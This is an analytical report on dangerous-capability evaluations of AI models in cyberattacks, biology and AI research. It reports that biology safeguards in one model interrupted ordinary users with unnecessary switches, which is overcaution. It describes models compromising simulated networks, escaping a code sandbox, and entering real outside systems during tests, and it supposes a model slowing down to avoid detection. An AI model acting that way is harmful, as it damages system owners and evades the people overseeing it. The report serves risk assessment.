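| AgentCyberRange, network part | Eight simulated company networks | Yes | In some networks | An AI agent, in some networks |

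### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI says the network also went through threat modelling and a security review.

AISI tested three OpenAI models on it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median times and costs:

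| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per success | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per success | – | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. The time of 5 hours 18 minutes and cost of $50 often quoted in news reports are from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

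Thesis9 reports that both Astra models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its ranges before. On a range with a planted route, a model can succeed by recognising a familiar weakness, so a tester may never find out whether it can do more.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until the following year, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The NCSC published a response titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

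The test's main limitation is a set-up error that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI compares them to an attacker who already has a foothold. Their successes are therefore strong evidence that the Astra models can move through a well-built network, but weak evidence that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to measure these two abilities separately in the next version.

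The same mistake apparently gave Sol the head start too, which makes its failure more informative. AISI cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

The network also had automated security controls but no security team, so the models could take as long as they needed. Suppose that a team would eventually notice and stop the attack, and that its chance of doing so is the same in every hour. If it takes *R* hours on average, an attack that needs *T* hours finishes first with probability

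e^(−*T*/*R*).

The table applies this to the times on Zero Energy, with hypothetical values for *R*.

| Average time until a team stops the attack | GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run | GPT-6.2 Astra, median | GPT-6 Astra, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 41% | 8% | Under 1% |
| 1 day | 80% | 53% | 17% |
| 1 week | 97% | 91% | 78% |

Both models succeeded in every completed run, but against a team that responds within about a day, GPT-6.2 Astra could be roughly three times as likely to finish. Success rates from a range without responders can't show this difference. The calculation assumes that the models would behave the same way under observation. A model that tried to avoid attention might work more slowly but would also be harder to detect.

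Zero Energy also differs from real networks in ways that make it easier to attack in some respects and harder in others. It is smaller than most corporate networks, so there is less to search, but it has no cloud systems and no real users to deceive, so there are fewer ways in. The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is appropriate for measuring capability, but the result doesn't show what the public could do with the released model. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker using the public version would have to keep the model cooperating for hours while OpenAI monitored the account, so an attack like those on Zero Energy would be much harder, though AISI did not measure by how much.

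AISI concludes that the models can compromise a more secure network without human help, and it considers the results a lower bound on their abilities. That conclusion is reasonable when the attacker already has a foothold and faces no human defenders.

### FrontierCyber and real products

Even a careful simulation is only as realistic as its designers can make it. Irregular's FrontierCyber instead tests models on current off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model gets an objective that testers can verify, such as changing a text message without permission, but no hint about where to look. Every run of a challenge starts from the same configuration. Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty, then adjusts the estimate after seeing what models achieve.

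In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%. A low score here is more worrying than the same score on a range, because each success is an attack that works on a widely used product. Some of the unsolved challenges may have no solution, since nobody planted a vulnerability in them.

Irregular describes three of Sol's successes. One was the database flaw that let read-only users change data and also run commands on the server. Irregular estimates that an experienced person would need several days to find and exploit it. Another flaw affected fully updated phones from a major manufacturer and let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files.

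In the third, Sol had to escape from a sandbox for running code. It noticed that the software's developers had added a bug fix to their source code 55 minutes before the test began, and realised that the installed version might still have the flaw. It completed the challenge five hours after the fix appeared. Users did not receive the corrected version until four days after the fix, so an attacker with the same skill would have had more than three days to use the exploit. A model could not have done this on Zero Energy, where it had no internet access to watch for new fixes.

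GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the flaws. In the spring, it completed The Last Ones in at most three of ten attempts. Despite those failures, it posed more than a minor threat to real systems, because it could already find serious flaws in products that people use.

Irregular later tested GPT-6 Astra and Sol on a newer version of FrontierCyber with 226 challenges:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
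|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The set had grown by 29 challenges and Sol's total by 15. Unless Irregular also replaced some older challenges, Sol either solved about half of the new ones or solved some it had failed in July. Its first score may therefore have understated what it could do.

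Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. Below the Elite level, predicted difficulty was a poor guide to where the models would succeed. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use results on a range to predict results on a real target by judging which is harder. AISI faces a similar problem with Zero Energy, which it considers significantly harder than The Last Ones, though it can't say by how much.

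FrontierCyber's challenges are also simplified. Each covers one product, so a success is closer to passing a component test than to completing a whole operation. Sol was still often unreliable at whole operations. Irregular says the targets keep their production defences, but the browser that Astra attacked had its sandbox switched off.

Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. AISI considers Zero Energy a hardened target and cites Astra's success there to support OpenAI's Critical rating of the model. The two findings are compatible because a company network can follow good security practice and still be easier to attack than the best-protected products. OpenAI's definition of Critical uses the word "hardened" without distinguishing between the two.

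### AgentCyberRange and a simulated defender

Neither Zero Energy nor FrontierCyber shows how a model copes when someone responds to its attack. *AgentCyberRange*, published in June 2026, comes closer. Its network part consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, of which 43 lie on an attack route and 113 are decoys.

Some of the networks run antivirus software or contain honeypots, fake services that reveal an intruder who interacts with them. In others, an AI agent defends the network and responds to suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins or noisy scans. Some machines restart from time to time, so the attacker needs a reliable way to regain access.

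A separate part of the test uses 15 real web applications with 110 flaws. The researchers added 36 of these flaws. Of the rest, 56 were already public and 18 were previously undisclosed. The model receives only the application's address and has to find the flaws itself.

The researchers tested six models three times on each task. The table gives the average success rate and, in brackets, the share of targets where at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

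| Model | Web flaws | Network targets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% (28.2%) | 31.7% (43.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% (26.4%) | 15.0% (22.0%) |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% (20.9%) | 13.0% (19.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% (18.2%) | 12.2% (19.5%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% (15.5%) | 11.4% (19.5%) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% (8.2%) | 5.7% (12.2%) |

The network scores give partial credit for machines a model takes over along the way, so GPT-5.5's 31.7% doesn't mean it completed nearly a third of the attacks. The best models took over almost everything on some networks but never got past the entry point on others.

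On the defended networks, when antivirus software deleted a malicious file, a model could alter the file and quickly regain access. But the models repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Simple automatic blocking often failed to stop them, but a person reading the logs would have had a good chance of noticing the attack. This supports the early caveat about alerts, at least for models of GPT-5.5's generation.

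The models faced other obstacles besides the defences. In one network, they broke into the company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that led to the next system. They also spent many steps on decoys. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 about specific weaknesses in the networks, its score rose only to 46.3%, so finding the weaknesses was only part of the difficulty.

The web results also suggest that planted weaknesses are harder to find when they are further from the starting page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away, but only 11% of those six away. A range whose weaknesses are close to the starting page would therefore overstate the model's ability on an application whose flaws are further away.

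The gap between GPT-5.5's score and 100% still doesn't measure the effect of realistic conditions, because the averages combine defended and undefended networks and each network attempt ended after 500 steps or two hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so the model would have failed all 12 runs under a two-hour limit.

The scoring can also miss real abilities. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image and video workflows, that might let an attacker take control of the service. The flaw didn't count towards the score because it wasn't on the researchers' list.

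### Tests that reached real systems

Some of the evidence about real systems came by accident. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered real outside systems while taking security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most cases the models used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials.

These incidents show that some real systems are no better protected than the early ranges. They weaken the argument that success on an undefended range has little bearing on real systems, because an attacker can look for targets that resemble the range.

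Reports of models breaking into real systems don't show how often a model would succeed, because they leave out the systems that models tried and failed to enter. Gaining access is only one stage of an operation like The Last Ones, and a break-in that used an exposed password provides no evidence about hardened targets.

The record of real attacks is also mixed. When Martin wrote in September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and that they exploited no new weaknesses.

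The NCSC did not say which open models they used. If those models resembled GLM-5.1 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored about 12% on AgentCyberRange's networks, then models that rarely complete a range can still help attackers who pick easy targets and have suitable software. A low range score would then be a poor reason to consider such a model harmless.

### Which way the ranges erred

The early ranges made GPT-5.6 Sol look more capable against defended networks than it was. Sol usually completed The Last Ones, but it never completed Zero Energy or the better-protected Doing Life. AISI was therefore roughly right to limit its claim about Sol to small, weakly defended networks. The same probably applies to GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which did no better than Sol on The Last Ones, although AISI's Zero Energy results do not include them.

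Anyone who applied the same discount to the two Astra models would have underestimated what they could do against automated defences and without a planted route, at least once they had a foothold.

Failures on the ranges, by contrast, understated the danger to weakly protected targets. GPT-5.5 and Sol often failed to complete simulated operations while they were already finding serious flaws in real products, and models from four developers got into real systems using simple methods.

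None of these tests had a human security team responding to the attack. AgentCyberRange used an AI agent as its defender. A human team would test evasion, the one skill in Irregular's short tests that has barely improved since December 2025.

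## Biology: high test scores and weak results in the laboratory

In cybersecurity, a model can attempt a whole attack by itself, because the tools and most of the targets are software. Making a virus takes physical work, which a person usually has to do while the model advises. An end-to-end test in biology therefore has to measure what people achieve in a real laboratory with a model's help. Such tests are slow and expensive, so developers have mostly relied on written tests to decide on biological safeguards.

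### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

Whether a model beats human experts depends heavily on the test. OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work when it assessed GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

| Test | Format | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Multiple choice, with images | Median 22.1% | All models above it |
| ProtocolQA, 108 rewritten questions | Short written answers | Median 42%, consensus 54% | All models below both |
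| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions on unpublished procedures | Short written answers | 80th percentile 36.4% | GPT-5.3-Codex close to earlier models |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | Not reported | GPT-5.3-Codex close to GPT-5.2-Codex |

The virology result is less impressive than it sounds, because the median expert gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. A model could beat that expert and still fail most of them. The results also don't show that the models know more about virology than about ordinary laboratory procedures, because different experts took the two tests and the formats differed.

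When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it cautiously counts refusals on these tests as correct answers. GPT-5.2 Thinking refused, or gave a deliberately limited answer to, 30% of the tacit-knowledge questions. If it had answered 60% of the rest correctly, its score without this adjustment would have been 42%, but OpenAI would have treated it as 72%.

Newer models are further ahead of the experts. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on what appears to be the same virology test, with the same expert score of 22.1%. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.

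It did much worse on a test of designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to drop that test. The automatic grader may accept designs that would not work and reject some that would, so even a high score would be weak evidence of success in a laboratory.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also wrote the virology questions, describes the model as highly capable in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), but reports mixed changes from earlier models rather than a clear jump. OpenAI rated the model High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

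### A randomised trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, had criticised OpenAI's written biology tests in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop AI models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but no authority over the design.

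The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

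Everyone had safety training and four hours of training in how to use AI models, but no other instruction. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions and had to figure out for themselves which materials they needed.

The five tasks were pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they resemble reverse genetics, the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless type of virus that doctors use in gene therapy. The main outcome was completion of three tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

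| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Rate the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and forecasters predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because only nine people finished. If AI access had doubled a novice's odds of finishing, about six of the nine would have come from the AI group on average, but a split at least as unfavourable to AI as the actual one would still have occurred about 15% of the time. If AI access had tripled the odds, such a split would have occurred about 5% of the time.

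Suppose someone believed before the trial that there was a 20% chance AI doubled the odds and an 80% chance it made no difference. The result should lower the 20% to about 10%. If they had instead given a 20% chance to a tripling, it should fall to about 4%. The trial is therefore better at ruling out a very large effect than a moderate one. In the earlier example, safeguards were worth having at any probability above 5%, so by that threshold they would still be worth having in the first case but not the second.

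Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true factor lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%.

A factor of 1.42 could matter in a long operation. If it applied independently to each of five steps, it would multiply the chance of finishing all five by nearly six. The trial gives little sign of such compounding. The same analysis gives a factor of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, whereas independent gains of 1.42 on each would give 2.9. One possible reason is that the few people who could finish all three tasks were also the ones who needed the least help.

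The clearest benefit was in cell culture, which the AI group completed about six days sooner. The evidence does not firmly support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that AI improved performance on this task. In the full groups, the difference in completion rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The difference was significant among regular attenders (P = 0.025), but that was one of several comparisons, and excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

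The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate at every step except the end of DNA assembly. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. Still, they suggest that AI helped novices start tasks and get further, even when they didn't finish. Counting only completed workflows would not have shown this, just as counting only completed attacks doesn't show partial progress on a cyber range.

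### Why good answers did not produce finished work

Some of the failures came from the models' advice rather than from participants' manual skill. To assemble DNA, participants needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend materials, and the models often made mistakes in both. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates. The models were more useful for cell culture, where participants mostly needed step-by-step instructions.

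Other skills are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells and recognising healthy ones are easier to learn by watching someone. As the weeks passed, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can get more from a model than novices can. Experts write most of the questions in biology tests, and they know which terms to use. A novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

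Anthropic saw something similar a year later with Mythos 5.1. The model's mistakes included errors of scale and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught these mistakes more often, while less knowledgeable users tended to carry them forward.

Another explanation is that the participants had not learned to use the models well. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But participants who were struggling may have asked the models more questions, which could hide a real benefit. The trial can't show how much of the gap came from tests that overstate the models' usefulness and how much from participants using the models poorly.

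### Task difficulty and the age of the models

The trial was easier than a real project. The laboratory was fully equipped, the materials were on site, and the DNA task was simpler than much real work of that kind. Participants also never had to join the tasks into one continuous workflow, so the trial was closer to a set of physical component tests taken by the same person than to an end-to-end test. It did not show whether the nine people who finished could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

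In other ways it was harder, because participants could not ask anyone for help, study the subject at home or continue after the eight weeks, all of which someone with a serious purpose could do. Ho and Berg had warned that a laboratory trial could err in both directions, and this one probably did.

The difficulty also made the effect of AI harder to measure. If almost nobody finishes a task with or without a model, the completion rates will be similar even if the model helps a lot. Because so few people in the internet group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Cell culture was more informative because about half of the internet group could do it. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies or longer trials, so that enough people finish for a comparison.

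The models were also old by the time the results came out in February 2026. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results to estimate the worst that leading models could enable, especially once developers add specialised tools.

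Later models are better at some of the computational work. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to predict how well RNA sequences would perform, then design better ones. On average, its predictions beat those of at least 90% of the 57 people who had taken the same test, many of them specialists. The task differs from assembling DNA, but the result suggests newer models might make fewer of the errors with sequences that held back the AI group in the trial.

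Laboratory automation could also make models more useful, because it reduces the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using harmless organisms. A simulation can measure whether a model can plan and direct the work, but not how often the physical steps would fail. Hong and colleagues did not study automated laboratories, so their results don't show how much a model could help someone with access to one.

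### Safeguards adopted before the trial

Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards before any of this laboratory evidence existed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its evidence included knowledge questions, computer-based virology tasks, expert assessments, and trials in which people planned how to acquire a weapon. Hong and colleagues describe the few earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, as very small or short.

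In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology, the first of its models to get that label. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold and described the decision as precautionary. The same was true of its decision on GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity seven months later.

The trial tested Anthropic's decision fairly directly, because participants could use Opus 4, among other models, without the filters Anthropic had added for the public. The results make it unlikely that Opus 4 and its contemporaries turned novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. That was the more alarming possibility in 2025, and the high test scores had made it seem plausible.

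But the results would not have given Anthropic a clear reason to remove the protections. They are consistent with AI doubling a novice's success rate, and whether that counts as significant help depends on the definition. The upper estimate for a typical laboratory task, a 2.62-fold increase, is well below the fivefold threshold Anthropic had set in its own planning trial. However, the two trials measured different things, and even a doubling could matter for a catastrophic weapon.

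A developer could not have waited for this evidence either, because the results appeared about nine months after Opus 4's release, when Anthropic already had more capable models. If a laboratory trial takes longer than the time between models, its main use is to show how far written tests overstate how much a model helps. Developers can then adjust the next model's test results for that gap, although the gap may shrink as models improve.

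The precautions also interrupted ordinary users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 switched to a less capable model when its safeguards detected a sensitive biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these switches by about 85%. The update was meant to reduce false alarms, including those triggered by everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Most of the earlier interruptions were therefore unnecessary by Anthropic's own later standard, which supports making the safeguards more precise rather than removing them.

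### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher threshold

By 2026, the harder question for Anthropic was whether its leading models had reached CB-2, its higher biology threshold, which concerns whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In its safety document for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

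Mythos 5.1's component scores again differed from the experts' assessments. Anthropic asked biology experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. The experts considered the scenarios they developed with it largely feasible, but when Anthropic's own science fellows tried a similar exercise, reviewers rated the fellows' plans only marginally feasible.

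In a separate exercise, teams with AI specialists planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of teams with plant disease experts apart from those of teams with general microbiologists. One team with general microbiologists beat an expert team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

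This is evidence that a model can make up for some missing expertise. But the general microbiologists had doctorates, and the experts still noticed technical problems that the model missed. Anthropic concluded that the model had too few original ideas and too little strategic judgement to replace a leading expert. It also found that the model sometimes misrepresented published research and gave overconfident estimates.

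MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the decision relied heavily on exercises like these. Human judges can notice weaknesses that an automatic score would miss, but the exercises take time and involve few people. One of the three chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 0, while the other two compared it to a knowledgeable expert.

In November 2026, Anthropic also placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from another planning exercise, in which participants had 16 hours to complete a task. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In the exercise's two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

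No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, though, and Anthropic found that the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The model made people much faster but did not make their plans workable, which resembles the pattern in the 2025 laboratory trial.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had put the model over the threshold. He was concerned about a later model, because he expects someone will eventually find a way around the current weaknesses and produce a sudden change. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

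That could happen without a new model. Anthropic had found that better prompts and supporting software partly corrected Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, although gaps in knowledge and original thinking remained. If an outside team later found a much better method, an exercise completed before release would not have measured its effect. Mowshowitz also wanted Anthropic to explain which higher scores would have triggered the threshold. If Anthropic set a feasibility score in advance and repeated the exercise when better tools appeared, it would be more likely to notice the change, though a large jump between two exercises could still come without warning.

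## AI research and self-replication: solved task suites and the whole job

AI R&D-4, Anthropic's original threshold for AI research, concerned the ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job, whereas its higher biology threshold concerns replacing rare experts. Developers worry about a model that can do AI research because it could speed up the development of stronger models, perhaps so much that people can't test them or build safeguards in time.

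A job is harder to turn into a test than a cyberattack is, because it has no flag to capture, it lasts for months, and much of it is deciding what is worth doing and working with colleagues. Self-replication, in which a model copies itself to another machine and runs there, is easier to define, but two of the best-known studies of it seem to contradict each other.

### How Anthropic's task suites filled up

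Anthropic's component tests for AI research included a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software, and two internal suites. One suite includes speeding up kernels (low-level programs that run on AI chips), training a language model, writing a compiler and forecasting time series. Anthropic decided in advance what scores would be low enough to easily rule out AI R&D-4.

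Claude Opus 4.5 only just reached those scores in November 2025. Anthropic still placed it below the threshold, arguing that the model would not stay coherent over several weeks or investigate and collaborate as a junior researcher does. The company expected such gaps to become normal, with models soon solving every well-defined short task that human experts can do while still failing at much longer work.

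Opus 4.6 saturated most of the automated tests three months later. On one kernel task, the model used an experimental scaffold to make a program run 427 times as fast, exceeding the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic equated with about 40 hours of expert work. With the standard scaffold, it achieved less than half that speed-up and fell below the 40-hour mark. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with very good scaffolding might be close to AI R&D-4.

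With the task suites nearly saturated, Anthropic surveyed its staff. It first asked 18 heavy users of Opus 4.5, and none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. It then ran the 16-person survey on Opus 4.6 that Mowshowitz criticised.

### Whether a staff survey is an end-to-end test

A survey is a forecast by people who have watched the model do parts of the job. It isn't an end-to-end test in the usual sense, because no model attempts the whole job. The respondents have some evidence that a task suite lacks, such as how often the model misunderstands a project or needs someone to step in. But they mostly see it working with a person who handles the parts it doesn't, so they have to imagine what it would do alone.

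METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) confirms Mowshowitz's suspicion that the most reassuring answer available in the survey on Opus 4.6 was a less than 50% chance of replacement within three months. In the earlier example, safeguards were worth having at any probability above 5%, so even if every respondent had chosen that answer, the result could not have justified leaving the safeguards off.

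The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, and its opening said that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached that level. The table with the key question asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

Anthropic contacted five employees about their more worrying answers. One of them never directly said that the model fell short, and Anthropic thought this person had been answering a different question. That left 15 of the 16 answers below 50% and one unclear.

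METR, however, saw no reason to think that Anthropic's follow-up had put strong pressure on employees, although it had seen only summaries. METR also agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on the model having been public for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Neither piece of evidence came from the survey, and the second did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

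A mistaken verdict would also have changed less than one might expect. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security, one of the two safeguards that AI R&D-4 required. The other was a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had promised such a report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 within days of release. It therefore took precautions against a capability that it formally concluded the model lacked.

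That reply does not address Anthropic's other use of the survey, as evidence in its February 2026 Risk Report that the danger from automated research was very low. METR objected that a model could greatly speed up AI progress without replacing anyone. If it did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, everyone surveyed could still answer no.

In a closer approximation to an end-to-end test, a model would have a new employee's access and assignments for several weeks, and managers would then judge the results. Claude Mythos Preview attempted a much smaller task, an unpublished machine-learning project, and missed the final insight, partly because of a time limit. Such a project can show whether a model completes one piece of research, but not whether it can do the whole job.

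### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

By April 2026, Anthropic was also judging the speed of its research as a whole. In the safety document for Mythos Preview, quoted by METR researcher Kwa (2026), the company put AI's contribution "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. It said AI helped mostly with engineering rather than research judgement.

In March, the median employee in an Anthropic survey reported a larger effect, a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives reasons to doubt that figure, including that people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

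The two figures can both be right, because research also needs computing power for experiments. In a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that Kwa uses, making researchers *U* times as productive, with the same computing power, speeds up progress by a factor of

*S* = *U*^0.55.

Doubling the pace then requires researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. The table applies the formula to the figures Anthropic's staff have reported. The February figure comes from the safety document for Opus 4.6, as quoted in *The Memo* (2026), and the last figure is informal.

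| Date | Speed-up reported by staff | Overall speed-up by the formula | Other estimate of the overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2× (median) | 1.5× | – |
| March 2026 | 4× (median) | 2.1× | Well short of 2× (Anthropic, April) |
| November 2026 | About 12× | 3.9× | About 2× (METR) |

Either employees overestimate the help they get or the formula gives too high a result. Supporting the first explanation, software developers in a 2025 METR experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Supporting the second, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, so it may now take a tenfold speed-up of researchers to keep progress at twice its old pace. On that model, the informal reports of 12× fit METR's estimate well. We therefore can't infer the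 pace of research from a productivity survey without an agreed way to convert one into the other.

Kwa tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, then under a standard economic model, each researcher would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, the company's progress would then be about 1.8 times as fast.

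The result depends on how much the extra code is worth, because AI tends to write more lines for the same job. With a rough correction for this, Kwa gets a researcher speed-up of only 1.8 to 2.1 times, which would make overall progress 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Kwa still thinks researchers were probably more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

### How the new threshold held up

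Anthropic's policy from July 2026 makes the pace of progress a formal threshold. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and when the cause is plausibly AI rather than, say, more computing power. Anthropic's published position then moved quickly:

| Date | Document | Position |
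|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Risk Report | Research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| September 2026 | Safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Early November 2026 | Securities filing | "May imminently meet" the threshold |

The August position comes from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), and the September figure comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that a later document, for a Haiku model, gave a figure of about 1.7.

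The August statement may have been out of date when Anthropic published it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

METR had unusually good access by then. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the question, studied internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

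This is closer to an end-to-end measurement than a survey is, because it looks at what the company's research produced. But METR measured the pace partly with an index of benchmark scores, and much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The measure of the whole job therefore still depends partly on component tests. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

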